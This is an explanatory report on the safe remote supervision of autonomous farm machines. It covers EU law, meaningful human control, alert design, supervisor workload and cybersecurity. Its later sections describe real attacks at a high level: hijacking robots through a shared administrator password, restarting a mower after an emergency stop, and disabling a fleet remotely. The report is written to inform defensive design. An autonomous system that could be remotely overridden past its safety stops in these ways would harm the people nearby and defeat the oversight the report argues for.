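where *W* is the width of the picture in pixels, *s* the width of the person, *d* their distance and *θ* the camera's angle of view. With a 90-degree camera and a picture 1,280 pixels wide, a child 30 cm across is 19 pixels wide at 10 m. If a weak signal cuts the picture to 640 pixels, the child shrinks to 10 pixels, and in one of six small windows on a tablet there may be nothing recognisable left. Sending more pixels has a cost. Nunoo (2025), in *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, cites measurements in which the video delay grew markedly with resolution.

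A frozen picture is worse than a blurred one because the fault is harder to notice. The screen should show the age of the newest image, and the start button should lock if that image is more than about a second old.

An active link also doesn't prove that a supervisor is there. The tablet can be connected while it lies in a jacket in the hall, and section 3.2.4 does not require the machine to check whether anyone is there. A maker can solve this by having the supervisor sign in at the start of each shift. If nobody acknowledges an important alert within a minute or so, the machine should stop and the alert should go to a second person.

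### Remote orders when something on the machine has failed

Read literally, section 3.2.4 allows remote orders, including the stop, only while the view and the protective devices are working. The stop button should work even when they fail, but the consequences of the literal reading depend on what has failed.

Suppose first that a laser scanner fails while the harvester is moving. Elsewhere, the Regulation requires protective devices to "remain fully effective or give a stop command", so the harvester should already be braking. The supervisor's stop is a backup for the unlikely case where this automatic response fails too, and the literal reading would remove it in that case.

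If a camera fails while the scanner still works, there may be nothing to stop the harvester automatically, and under the literal reading the supervisor's stop would not work either. A maker who keeps the stop button working can use the technical documentation to cite the Regulation's rule against impeding stops.

The condition works differently when the harvester has already stopped across a farm track with a failed scanner. The supervisor would like to move it ten metres into the field, but section 3.2.4 forbids this. The literal reading is inconvenient here, but it is right. Without the scanner, the supervisor would have to watch for obstacles, and a remote supervisor reacts too slowly to prevent a collision that way, so somebody has to go out and drive the machine.

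### What makes control meaningful

A person with a stop button and a video feed may still have little control over what a machine does. Philosophers and lawyers discuss this problem under the name *meaningful human control*. According to *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on turning the idea into design properties, the term comes from debates about autonomous weapons. If nobody understands or directs what such a weapon does, it is hard to say who is responsible for the people it kills. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called *tracking* and *tracing*.

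Tracking means that the people and the machine, taken as one system, respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. On a farm, the reason not to injure a worker outweighs the reason to finish before it rains, so a harvester that stops for a worker tracks the more important reason. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) explains that a system has to recognise its surroundings accurately before it can respond to the right reasons. If a detector misses a crouching child, the system therefore fails the tracking condition, even if everyone involved meant well.

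A machine can also follow its instructions perfectly and fail to achieve their purpose. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes *proximal* tracking, which concerns the reasons closest to the action, from *distal* tracking, which concerns the more general aims behind them. A sprayer that stays within two centimetres of the farmer's route tracks the proximal reason, but if the wind carries the spray over a footpath, it does not meet the farmer's distal aim of not harming the neighbours.

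Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. Good behaviour by the machine does not make up for the lack of such a person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), exclude systems without this link to a person "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive they may be".

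The tracing condition suits machines that many people have a part in. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) notes that, on this account, only some of those people need to meet the conditions. That standard is too weak for a field machine. An engineer at the factory may know exactly how often the cameras miss people in tall rice, while the supervisor, a student hired for the harvest, does not. The system would pass the tracing test, but the only person able to act at the time would not know when to distrust the screen.

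A stricter working definition is therefore more useful on a farm. Control is meaningful if a person has the information, time, authority and ability to change what the machine does, and can be held responsible for it. The maker supplies most of the information and ability. The employer grants the authority and largely determines how much time the supervisor has by deciding how many machines they look after.

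### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out human oversight for high-risk AI systems. It does not bind field machinery directly, but the Commission's coming rules for machinery must reflect it. High-risk systems must allow people to oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the degree of autonomy and the setting. The maker either builds these measures in or specifies them for the user to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

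- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a system reports
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

The first and third abilities resemble tracing, since both are about understanding. The article has no counterpart to tracking because it covers what the person can do, while other articles, such as the one on accuracy and robustness, cover the machine's behaviour. The article also doesn't mention time, although oversight can hardly be effective if the supervisor has two seconds to act.

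The fourth ability, overriding the system's output, may conflict with the Machinery Regulation. If a detector's output is "person ahead", a supervisor who could override it from a tablet could drive the machine over that person. The Regulation requires the safety functions to keep running whatever the supervisor orders. The two laws are compatible if "appropriate and proportionate" means that only somebody who is standing beside the machine and has checked the ground may overrule the detector. The new machinery rules should state this.

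### An alert without a usable picture

Suppose a combine halts in standing wheat at dusk, and the supervisor's tablet shows the alert "Person or animal detected, front left". The supervisor opens the camera view but sees only a grey blur because dust has coated the lens.

The combine meets the tracking condition while it stands still, because it is responding to the possibility that someone is there. If the supervisor could restart it on a guess, it would respond to their impatience instead. The tracing condition is less well met, because the supervisor may understand the combine in general but can't understand this particular stop.

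The supervisor has only some of the abilities Article 14 calls for. They can press stop, but the combine has already stopped. They can't monitor the machine or interpret its output, which is what they need to do now. Automation bias could also mislead them, because if the last nine alerts were thistles, they will tend to assume this one is too.

So the supervisor can only keep the combine stopped. That is enough for safety if the start button is locked, as section 3.2.4 requires when the supervisor can't see the working area, and if the farm lets the supervisor leave an expensive machine idle on a dry harvest evening until somebody has walked over to it. Without that authority, the supervisor will be under pressure to find a way to restart the combine. If the software accepted a restart while the picture was grey and the combine hit someone, it would be unfair to put all the blame on the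 person who pressed the button, because the maker had left it working.

If the combine is instead still moving and the alert reads "Conveyor bearing overheating", the supervisor again has no picture, but doesn't need one to press stop. Stopping for a false alarm delays work by a few minutes, while starting the machine by mistake can kill someone. A supervisor should therefore be able to stop a machine with very little information, but should need much more to start it.

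### What people notice on a supervisor's screen

Most of the experiments on supervising farm machines from a distance come from one group at the University of Manitoba in Canada, and most concern crop sprayers. The experiments measure *situation awareness*, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Someone in a cab gets much of this from sound, vibration and looking out of the window. In *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue that, for road vehicles, a remote operator's situation awareness differs so much from a driver's that remote operators need their own rules on training and equipment.

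To learn what a remote supervisor would be missing, Edet and Mann (2020), in *Visual Information Requirements for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, observed a sprayer operator at work and identified nine areas that the operator looked at. The operator looked ahead 39% of the time. In a separate article, *Remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines*, Edet and Mann (2020) reported that designers disagreed about whether to provide live video. Most of them thought it would reassure farmers that the work was going well, which is a different purpose from helping farmers notice a fault.

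Panfilov and Nunoo each tested whether it helps. Both recorded video of a small sprayer with staged faults, such as blocked nozzles or a boom at the wrong height. Volunteers in a laboratory then watched a simulated supervisor's display and reported the faults they noticed.

| | Panfilov (2017) | Nunoo (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 17, five with farming experience | 20, none with farming experience |
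| Display without extra video | Dials, icons and a field map | Red and green indicators and a forward view |
| Video added | Four camera views on a second screen | Views of the left and right booms on two more screens |
| Trials per person | 24, of about 2 minutes | 2, of about 10 minutes |
| Faults per trial | 5 or 6 | 8 |
| Correct with added video | 84.2% | 94% |
| Correct without it | 93.3% | 79% |
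| Average response time | Not measured | 3.0 s with video, 2.9 s without |

The two experiments had opposite results. A likely reason is the difference in pace. Panfilov's participants faced a fault every 20 to 24 seconds, so they risked missing a needle entering the red zone of a dial whenever they looked at the video. Accuracy fell most on the small dials, from 85% of answers correct with the video off to 72% with it on. Nunoo's participants had 75 seconds per fault on average, so they had time to check what an indicator meant by looking at the boom. The indicators also differed. Panfilov's icons for blocked nozzles changed from a green circle to a red square, and participants noticed about 96% of those faults with or without the video.

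Participants found few faults from video alone. Panfilov simulated broken sensors by showing some faults only on camera, and participants caught about 15% of them. They noticed 35% of the blocked nozzles but never noticed the sprayer leaving its path. Yet 82% called the video helpful for detecting malfunctions. Supervisors' opinions of a display are therefore weak evidence of how well they can control a machine with it. In research on partly automated cars, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires with measurements of what drivers do. Makers who test supervisors' displays should do the same.

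The figure of about three seconds also needs care because Nunoo's participants were sitting in front of the screen and expecting faults. The analysis left out responses more than two standard deviations faster or slower than the average, and the slow ones matter most for safety. The thesis concludes that video made responses faster, but its measurements show no significant difference. The gain in accuracy is better supported, although the statistical test treated 320 answers from 20 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

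Neither experiment staged a fault involving a person near the machine, so neither measured how reliably a supervisor can judge from a tablet that the ground is clear. The Regulation relies on that judgement before a remote start. Panfilov's eye-tracking data are not encouraging. By the end of the session, participants spent only about 30% of their time looking at the video screen, in glances of one or two seconds, mostly at the nozzle cameras. They paid much less attention to the forward view, where a walker would appear.

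Most participants in both experiments preferred video on demand (82% in Panfilov's and 75% in Nunoo's). This fits the interpretation of "non permanent" surveillance given above. A good display would use large indicators that change shape as well as colour, keep the video out of the way during normal work, and show the relevant camera view when an alert arrives.

### Attention during a long shift

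People are bad at watching for rare events. In an experiment that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour.

The farm simulations were too short to show whether the same thing happens to a supervisor of field machinery. Panfilov found that performance was slightly better after a ten-minute break, though not significantly, perhaps because the participants were still learning. But the participants never watched for more than about two minutes at a time. Nunoo's trials lasted ten minutes, and Nunoo acknowledges not testing fatigue over longer periods. A real supervisor may work an eight-hour day and see nothing happen for most of an hour before a wheel starts to sink.

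If a maker's risk assessment relies on the supervisor to watch the video and stop the machine when someone comes near, the design demands the kind of monitoring that the maker is supposed to avoid under section 1.1.6. Telling the supervisor to concentrate harder doesn't solve the problem, and neither does making them press a button every few minutes, which shows that they are awake but not that they have looked at the video. The machine has to detect the hazard, stop if necessary and then call the supervisor, who needs to concentrate only for the few minutes it takes to deal with the call.

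### Alerts that bring the supervisor back

Supervisors who are allowed to look away need an alert that gets their attention. Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann (2025), in *Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines*, tested two alerts on 25 people, one pairing a visual signal with sound and the other pairing it with vibration. *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines* (Ezeagba, 2025) describes the set-up, in which participants sat in a tractor cab and searched the internet on one screen while a simulated sprayer worked on another. This is closer to a real supervisor's day than watching dials constantly.

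In a quiet cab, people responded faster to the alert with vibration than to the one without. With tractor noise playing to simulate supervising in the field, response times did not differ significantly. People noticed both kinds of alert about equally well and preferred the one with vibration.

In a later comparison by Ezeagba, however, participants without farming experience responded significantly faster to the alert with sound. When each signal was used alone, visual warnings worked best for understanding the problem and judging its urgency, and vibration worked worst. A specification should therefore not name one best combination for everybody. The safest interpretation is that the visual part shows people what is wrong, while sound or vibration gets them to look. A supervisor with the tablet in a pocket won't see the visual part, so the alert needs both sound and vibration.

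The Regulation adds some requirements that are easy to overlook on a phone or tablet:

- Warnings must be unambiguous and easy to perceive, and the operator must be able to check at any time that the warning device works. An app can meet this with a test button that sends a real alert through the whole chain, from the machine to the tablet.
- Nobody should be able to disable a warning device unintentionally. A phone on silent is an obvious way to do so, which means the alert has to sound even in silent mode.
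- The information must not overload the operator. Section 3.2.4 requires alerts for situations that need the supervisor to intervene, so a note that the machine has finished a row belongs in a log.

The alert should also be worded so that the supervisor knows which machine it is, what it has done and where to look, as in "Harvester 2 stopped: possible person, front left, 40 seconds ago". If it only says "Fault 217", the supervisor has to look up the code. The alert should come with two pictures, one from the moment of detection and one from now. If the first shows a picker and the second doesn't, the picker may still be close by, perhaps out of the camera's view.

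When several alerts arrive together, the display should rank them by danger, because listing them in order of arrival can put a blocked nozzle above a fire. Alerts from machines that are still moving should appear above those from machines that have stopped safely.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Much of the business case for driverless machines depends on one person supervising several. Panfilov cites orchard trials in which one supervisor monitored several partly autonomous tractors and productivity was about 30% higher than with ordinary drivers. Part of that gain came from better routes, steady speed and the lack of breaks. *Economics of autonomous equipment for arable farms* models UK farms and finds that constant on-site supervision removes much of the cost saving, but that its overall results hold with on-site supervision for up to half the time. One person supervising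 two machines would meet that limit if their time were divided evenly.

The usual estimate divides the time a machine works without help by the time it takes to help it, and adds one:

*N* = *T*(alone) / *T*(help) + 1

If each machine runs for 20 minutes between requests and each request takes 4 minutes, one supervisor can manage *N* = 20/4 + 1 = 6 machines. While the supervisor helps one machine, the other five work, and each needs attention just as its turn comes.

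This works only if the machines take turns. In practice their requests overlap. Each machine needs help for 4 minutes in every 24, or one-sixth of the time. If the six machines are independent, the chance that two or more need help at the same moment is

1 − (5/6)⁶ − 6 × (1/6) × (5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.26

or about 26%. The true figure is higher, because a machine that has to wait for the supervisor goes on needing help, which makes further overlaps more likely. A standard queueing model takes this into account. It assumes that requests come at random, that the time to deal with them varies, and that the supervisor handles one at a time. With *N* machines, the probability that *k* of them need help is proportional to

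*N*! / (*N* − *k*)! × (4/20)^*k*

| Machines | Two or more need help, if independent | Two or more need help, with a queue | Average wait for the supervisor | Machines working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 5% | 0.7 min | 1.6 |
| 3 | 7% | 15% | 1.5 min | 2.4 |
| 4 | 13% | 28% | 2.6 min | 3.0 |
| 5 | 20% | 43% | 4.0 min | 3.6 |
| 6 | 26% | 58% | 5.7 min | 4.0 |

With six machines, a stopped harvester waits almost six minutes on average before the supervisor looks at it, and the sixth machine adds less than half a machine's work. The supervisor also has hardly any time to rest. Under Section 1.1.6, makers are to avoid "a machine-determined work rate", which is what a supervisor has when working through a queue of alerts all day.

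The ratio is sensitive to the four minutes allowed for each request. After switching from one machine to another, a supervisor needs time to work out where the new one is and what it was doing. If that takes a minute, the ratio drops from six to five. If one request in ten needs a 30-minute trip to the field and the rest still take four minutes, the average rises to 6.6 minutes and the ratio falls to four. A farm can measure these times from the machine's logs in the first weeks. Until then, a reasonable limit for these inputs is three machines per person, or fewer if the work is near people or the crop is dry.

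A machine needs to be in a safe state while it waits for a supervisor to respond. Six minutes is too long to leave an alert unanswered if a harvester is still running, so the machine should stop automatically for any fault that could become dangerous before the supervisor responds. Designers should plan for the longest likely wait rather than the average, because some waits will be much longer than average.

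The calculation also assumes that each machine's problems are independent of the others'. On a real farm, low sun dazzles every camera facing west, a shower covers every lens, and a failed phone mast cuts off the whole fleet. If six machines stop together and each takes four minutes to deal with, the last one waits 20 minutes. That is tolerable if they are all standing in a field, but not if two have stopped across a road. The maker and the farm should therefore base the number of machines on the worst event that could affect all of them at once, and decide beforehand who else will help.

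## Preparing for misuse and unauthorised use

When several harvesters have stopped and rain is coming, a supervisor will be tempted to restart one without checking the camera image. This is foreseeable misuse by an authorised user. *Unauthorised use* means starting, moving or altering a machine without permission, in person or over a network. Passwords prevent some unauthorised use, but they don't stop a farmer from taping over a sensor on his own machine.

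Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, manufacturers have to consider foreseeable misuse when they design a machine and write its instructions. The design must prevent abnormal use that would create a risk. Warnings rank last among the protective measures, so a manufacturer that knows customers ride on its robot can't rely only on a warning in the manual.

### Six acts to plan for

| Act | Why someone would do it | Possible harm | Design response | Remaining risk |
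|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling a sensor | It keeps stopping the machine for no visible reason | The machine no longer detects people | Stop if a sensor is covered or unplugged; provide a slow manual mode for passing the obstacle | Someone feeds the controller a false "all clear" |
| Restarting without looking | The last nine alerts were thistles, and other machines are waiting | The machine hits the person it stopped for | Lock the start button until the supervisor has opened current views of every side | The supervisor opens the views but doesn't study them |
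| Riding on the machine | A lift to the end of a long row, or a dare | The rider falls under a wheel or into the tools | Leave no step or flat surface that invites riding; stop if a load sensor detects a rider | Someone clings to a part without a sensor |
| Using it outside its zone | The next field is unmapped or across a road | It meets traffic, ditches or people nobody planned for | Refuse autonomous mode outside the zone; require a driver between fields | The user draws the new zone badly |
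| A child pressing controls | Curiosity | Wheels or tools start with the child beside them | Require a key or code and then a second deliberate action | The child knows the code or finds an unlocked tablet |
| Theft | The machine stands unattended all night | The owner loses it, and it may hit someone on the way out | Refuse to start without an authorised key; report any movement | Thieves winch it onto a trailer and sell the parts |

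The first row has the best support. Salah Issa, who directs the University of Illinois's farm safety programme, told AgUpdate that an operator whose tractor keeps stopping for no apparent reason might eventually consider turning off the sensors. He pointed out that people already disconnect the seat switch that stops a mower's engine when the rider gets off. Issa's remark about tractors is a prediction, but the mower habit is a close precedent. The other rows are based on experience of how people behave around farm machines, because there seem to be no published counts of any of these acts on driverless ones.

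A maker can start collecting such counts from the machine's records. The time between an alert and the restart is especially useful. A supervisor who regularly restarts within two seconds can't have looked at four camera views, and the farm can raise this with them before anyone gets hurt. The records would also show whether the maker's false alarms had led to this habit.

A person riding on the machine can be hard to detect because its sensors usually face outwards. Someone who climbs on while the machine is standing still may disappear from the sensors' view, and the software could then wrongly classify the area as clear. This is another reason to allow an automatic restart only when the sensors have tracked a person all the way out of the danger zone.

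Issa's greatest concern was how driverless tractors will travel between fields. Ryan Jardon of John Deere told AgUpdate that the company's autonomous 8R tractor would work in a fixed area and stay off public roads. Mojo Autonomous Solutions, a Canadian start-up, moves its driverless tractor by trailer. A farmer in a hurry could avoid the trailer by mapping the lane as part of the field. The tractor would then drive along a road while still inside its operating zone. Software can check each new map against public road data and reject any that overlap a road, but such data often omits farm tracks and footpaths.

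Farms have to manage what the design can't prevent. A British code of practice for users, BS 8646:2023, covers training, hazard controls and emergency preparedness, according to BMTA's *New BSI guidance on safe and secure use of crop robots*.

### A permitted way past a false alarm

A farmer who has walked out to a tractor that won't drive past a thistle needs a way to move the tractor, and he will improvise one if the manufacturer hasn't provided it.

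Section 1.2.5 of Annex III to the European Union's Regulation allows for machines that sometimes have to operate with a guard removed or a protective device disabled. The mode selector must then do four things at once:

- disable all other control and operating modes
- permit hazardous functions only through controls that the operator has to keep holding
- permit them only in conditions of reduced risk, without hazards from linked sequences
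- prevent anyone from setting off a hazardous function by acting on the machine's sensors, deliberately or not

If a machine can't meet all four conditions, the selector must activate other measures that create a safe area for the work.

The farmer would select a slow manual mode at the tractor, which blocks autonomous mode and remote starting. He then switches off the implement and holds down a button while the tractor moves past the thistle at 2 km/h. With the brakes assumed earlier and 1.8 seconds for someone nearby to react, the tractor stops in 1.1 m, compared with 8.8 m at 12 km/h. It can't work autonomously again until he leaves manual mode, and leaving that mode turns the detector back on.

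The fourth condition matters most for machines that act on what they detect. For example, a sprayer that opens a nozzle when its camera detects a weed must not spray a mechanic who moves a hand in front of the lens.

People will misuse the manual mode too, probably by holding the button down with a cable tie. The maker can require the operator to release the button and press it again every 30 seconds. At 2 km/h the tractor covers about 17 m in that time, which is enough to pass an obstacle, but working a whole field this way would be very tedious.

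The selector must lock in each position. The maker may replace it with another method, such as a personal card or code, that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator. This provision gives makers a legal basis for granting operators different access rights on the same machine.

### Anyone may stop the machine, but few may start it

Anyone near the machine should be able to stop it without a key, a login or training, but only authorised people should be able to start, move or reconfigure it, because a wrong start is far more dangerous than a needless stop.

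| Person | Stop | Start or move | Change settings or software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Yes | No | No |
| Supervisor | Yes | Start it or send it to a safe position, with a working view and working protective devices | No |
| Trained operator on site | Yes | Yes, including after an emergency stop | Route, implement width and similar work settings |
| Mechanic | Yes | In a restricted maintenance mode | Replace and calibrate sensors, then test them |
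| Maker | Only under agreed conditions | No | Supply updates for the owner to install |

Section 3.3 of Annex III requires only that "if necessary, steps shall be taken to prevent unauthorised use of controls". The maker decides what is necessary through the risk assessment. It is hard to see how a maker could conclude that no steps are needed for a machine that is left overnight in an open field and has no cab to lock.

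The sensible interpretation of section 3.3 is that it concerns controls that can create a hazard, and that a lock or PIN must never prevent anyone from using a stop button. Read literally, its wording could also cover a walker who presses the emergency stop without permission, but that would conflict with the rule that emergency stops must be quick to reach and work at all times.

No one on the farm should be able to make the detector less sensitive than the maker's risk assessment allows. The Regulation rules out any change to the settings by an operator that could lead to a hazardous situation. The owner can choose the route and the speed within safe limits, but owning the machine doesn't give him the right to stop it from detecting other people.

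A lock meant to prevent unauthorised use can also keep out authorised users. *The Cybersecurity and Operational Resiliency Challenges in Agriculture* (Riashy, 2026), written by a consultant who spent eight years on farm machinery, warns that a lockout of even a few hours at planting or harvest can be very expensive. Many fields also have no reliable connection, so a machine can't depend on a distant server to identify the person beside it. Authorisation has to work locally, for example with a card and a short code, and a second person on the farm should have access in case the first loses the card.

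Each person needs their own card. If everybody uses the same code, somebody will write it on the machine, and the farm can't withdraw one seasonal worker's access without changing the code for everyone. The log also can't show who restarted the harvester.

### What needless and hostile stops cost

One objection to letting anyone stop the machine is that some people will do it for fun or to harm the farm. Suppose walkers on a footpath press the stop button three times in a ten-hour day, and each time somebody needs 20 minutes to reach the machine, check around it and restart it. The farm would lose an hour, or 10% of the working day, which is a serious nuisance in harvest week.

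Hiding or locking the stop buttons would not keep pranksters from halting the machine, because a machine that detects people has to stop when someone stands in front of it. Locking the buttons would also take away the only quick stop for someone whose colleague is under a wheel.

The farm can also reduce the disruption from needless stops. It can route the machine away from the path at busy times, put up a sign explaining what the stop button does, or have someone nearby who can restart the machine quickly. A camera that records who pressed the button may discourage repeat offenders, but it also films innocent walkers, so the farm will have to comply with privacy law. The machine should never delay a stop to check whether the person had a good reason to press the button.

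A forged stop command sent over a network might halt every machine of a particular model, whereas a person pressing a stop button halts only one. Suppose 200 machines need a visit from a technician before they can restart, and the local dealer has five technicians. At an hour per machine, each technician would need 40 hours, by which time the weather may have worsened. The rule that anyone may stop the machine should therefore apply only to people near it, and the machine should accept remote stop commands only from control units that its owner has paired with it.

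The checks for stopping a machine should be looser than those for starting one. If a supervisor's login expires in the middle of a shift, the tablet should disable the start button but keep the stop button working. The farm's operators also have to accept that someone with a radio jammer can stop a machine by blocking its link, because a machine that kept running after losing its link would be more dangerous.

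Riashy also warns about false satellite signals, which can make a machine miscalculate its position. The independent position check at the edge of the operating zone, which protects against ordinary receiver errors, would catch many of these attacks too.

### What the EU requires against tampering

Two more sections of the European Union's Annex III deal with software and attacks. Section 1.1.9, on *corruption*, covers accidental damage as well as deliberate tampering. Its main requirements are that:

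- connecting another device, directly or remotely, does not lead to a hazardous situation
- the maker identifies the software and data that are critical for safety and protects them adequately
- hardware that gives access to safety-critical software has protection too
- the machine can show at any time, in an easily accessible form, which software it needs to operate safely
- the machine collects evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, legitimate or not

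The fourth requirement is useful to a buyer of a second-hand harvester, who can compare the version on the screen with the maker's current list. The last requirement applies equally to a dealer's repair and a criminal's attack, which makes sense because the machine often can't distinguish them. Neither record would show tape over a lens, so the machine has to detect a covered sensor separately.

Section 1.2.1 also requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation", where appropriate to the circumstances and risks. An attack that uses a password shared by a whole product range is clearly foreseeable, because researchers have published examples. It is more debatable whether an attack by a state's intelligence service is foreseeable, although Riashy lists states among the likely attackers of farm machinery.

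A designer can limit what a successful attacker could do. The Regulation allows a supervisor to give only a short list of orders, which also limits somebody who has stolen the supervisor's login. That person could start the harvester at the wrong time, but couldn't steer it at anyone. The on-board detector would still stop the harvester for people, provided that the detector's software can't be changed over the remote link. The maker should therefore run the safety functions on a separate controller and require somebody at the machine to approve any update to that controller.

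The same section requires a *tracing log*, which records data about interventions and the versions of safety software that anyone uploads after the machine is sold or first used. Logging must stay enabled for five years after each upload.

Riashy puts the working life of most farm machines at 20 to 40 years, so a harvester could run for decades after the last required log has expired. Limited storage does not justify deleting the logs, because ten entries a day of 200 bytes each add up to only 29 MB in 40 years.

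The other gap is in who can use the log. Its stated purpose is "exclusively" to show that the machine complies with the Annex, after a reasoned request from a national authority. A farmer who wants to know who changed a setting before an accident can't rely on this provision. The purchase contract should therefore give the owner a separate log that records who acted, what they changed and when. The farm should keep a copy off the machine, where a thief or attacker can't erase it.

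For a driverless tractor covered by EU tractor law, the buyer would have to write these requirements into the contract.

### What researchers found in 2025 and 2026

In May 2026 the security researcher Andreas Makris showed that he could take over robots made by Yarbo, whose machines mow lawns and clear snow. Futurism's *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man* describes how Makris, in Germany, controlled a 200-pound (91 kg) mower nearly 6,000 miles away while a journalist from The Verge lay in front of it. The mower began to climb onto the journalist's chest, but he was unharmed.

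According to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026), every Yarbo robot had the same built-in administrator password, and the maker had left remote connections open. Access to one robot effectively gave access to all of them, as well as to cameras, locations and Wi-Fi passwords. Information Age's *Hacker hijacks robotic lawnmowers across the world* traces the problem to a feature that lets the company's engineers log in for diagnostics and upgrades. Information Age puts the number of robots at more than 11,000, while Fox News' *Robot mower flaw could open home network* puts it at roughly 6,000.

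Fox News reported that Yarbo accepted the core technical findings as accurate and began issuing fixes. Yarbo responded well, but the design was bad and the robots were already in people's gardens by then.

The most worrying detail for field machinery is that, according to Makris, an attacker could send a command to turn the mower back on after somebody had pressed the emergency stop. Such a stop gives false reassurance, because the person who pressed it may be kneeling beside the blades. The safest way to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on resetting is a mechanical latch that directly cuts power to the drive and tools, so that no network message can undo the stop. An assessor can test this by pressing the button and then trying every remote command.

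The demonstration also shows why remote commands must not be able to override on-board detection. With a reliable detector protected in this way, the mower would have stopped before it touched the journalist.

The largest recent finding on tractors concerned the AT2, a steering system from the Chinese company FJDynamics that farmers add to existing tractors. Felix Eberstaller and Bernhard Rader of Limes Security presented the finding at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. In *Talks & Presentations*, a lead researcher on the project, who uses the online name f0rw4rd, reports more than 46,000 affected tractors and describes worldwide tracking, manipulation of the system and possible safety risks. ThreatBeat's *Hackers make hay?* goes further and reports that the researchers could take full control of any of the tractors.

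"Full control" should be read cautiously, because a steering kit mainly turns the wheels. A driver in the seat can brake when the tractor swerves, but if nobody is on board, only the automatic stops can prevent a collision. Neither account mentions a response from FJDynamics, so owners should ask the company which software version fixes the problem and check that their tractors have it.

Some weaknesses expose data without giving an attacker control of the machine. Munro (2025), in *Exploiting AgTech connectivity to corner the grain market*, describes flaws in the devices and online services that collect yield figures from combines. An attacker could exploit these flaws to obtain the figures and bet on grain prices. Such flaws should still interest a safety assessor if the same device also carries commands to the machine.

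Makers have started to invite this kind of scrutiny. IPM Newsroom's *College students hacked into tractors. Manufacturers wanted them to do it* reports on two dozen students who tested tractors at Iowa State University in 2025. John Deere has paid outside researchers more than $1.5 million for reporting flaws since 2022, according to its *Hacker Heroes* (2025). The payments show that the company is looking for flaws, but not how many remain. A buyer learns more from an independent test of the exact model, with a list of what the testers found and what the maker has fixed.

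Tight security can also conflict with repair. In 2022 a hacker known as Sick Codes got into Deere tractors through their touch screens by making the computer start as if a dealer's technician were using it, according to Popular Science's *John Deere tractors are getting the jailbreak treatment from hackers*. Farmers have reason to want such access when a sensor fails in harvest week and the dealer is busy. If the only tool that lets them replace the sensor also unlocks everything else, some will use it, leaving the safety settings unprotected. It would be better to let any competent mechanic replace and test parts but keep the safety limits behind a separate lock.

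### Progress on a cybersecurity standard

ISO 24882 is a planned standard for the cybersecurity of farm and earth-moving machinery, including tractors. The vote on the draft ended on 3 March 2026, and CEN's *Agricultural machinery, tractors, and earth-moving machinery* (2025) gives 5 July 2027 as the planned publication date. That is more than five months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. Until the standard is published, makers must meet the Regulation without it, and they can't claim a presumption of conformity by following the draft.

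Buyers can already use the draft's contents list as a checklist and ask for evidence under each heading, though the details may change before publication. The list starts with a risk assessment covering what an attacker could damage, how an attack might happen, how severe the effects would be and how likely it is. The technical requirements cover authentic software updates, user access rights, separate access rights for diagnostics, logs of authorised and unauthorised access, and resistance to attacks meant to make a system unavailable.

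Riashy expects connected farm machinery to fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as well as the Machinery Regulation, with enforcement of the Act from 2027. The Act requires makers to handle reported weaknesses and supply security updates throughout a product's expected life. The maker of a harvester that works for 30 years could therefore have to support it for that long.

### When the maker can disable a machine

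In 2022 Russian troops stole tractors and other equipment from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine. Someone then disabled the machines remotely. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who says Deere did this with its own tool. Anyone relying on such a tool needs to know who can use it to disable machines.

The Ukrainian case is the best argument for remote disabling. A thief gains much less from a machine that won't start, and other thieves may learn to leave that model alone. Remote disabling could also save lives if a maker discovers that an update has stopped a driverless machine's detector from recognising people, and disables every affected machine that night. But disabling the stolen machines in the Ukrainian case did not bring them back, and their parts still had value.

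Doctorow argued that a moderately skilled hacker might be able to use the same tool, because Deere had built in a kill switch and, in his view, had poor security. He campaigns against such controls, and what happened in Ukraine does not show that an outsider could have sent the command. But he is right that a system that can disable any of a maker's machines becomes dangerous if someone breaks into it. Even without a break-in, a clerk can enter the wrong serial number, or a government or a criminal can pressure the system's operators.

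A hypothetical example compares the benefits and risks of remote disabling. Suppose a maker has 10,000 connected machines worth €200,000 each, thieves take ten a year, and remote disabling prevents half of these thefts. This saves €1 million a year. If an error or attack disabled the whole fleet for two days at harvest, and each machine lost €1,500 of work a day, the loss would be €30 million. One such event in 30 years would cancel the savings.

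Limiting how many machines the system can disable at a time would reduce the loss. With a limit of 20 disable commands a day, and staff who notice the problem on the first day, a two-day outage costs €60,000. An attacker who controls the maker's server might remove a limit stored there, so each machine should also require a second approval that the server can't produce, such as a code from the owner. A fleet-wide safety recall would need a separate procedure, with approval from several senior people and an immediate message to every owner.

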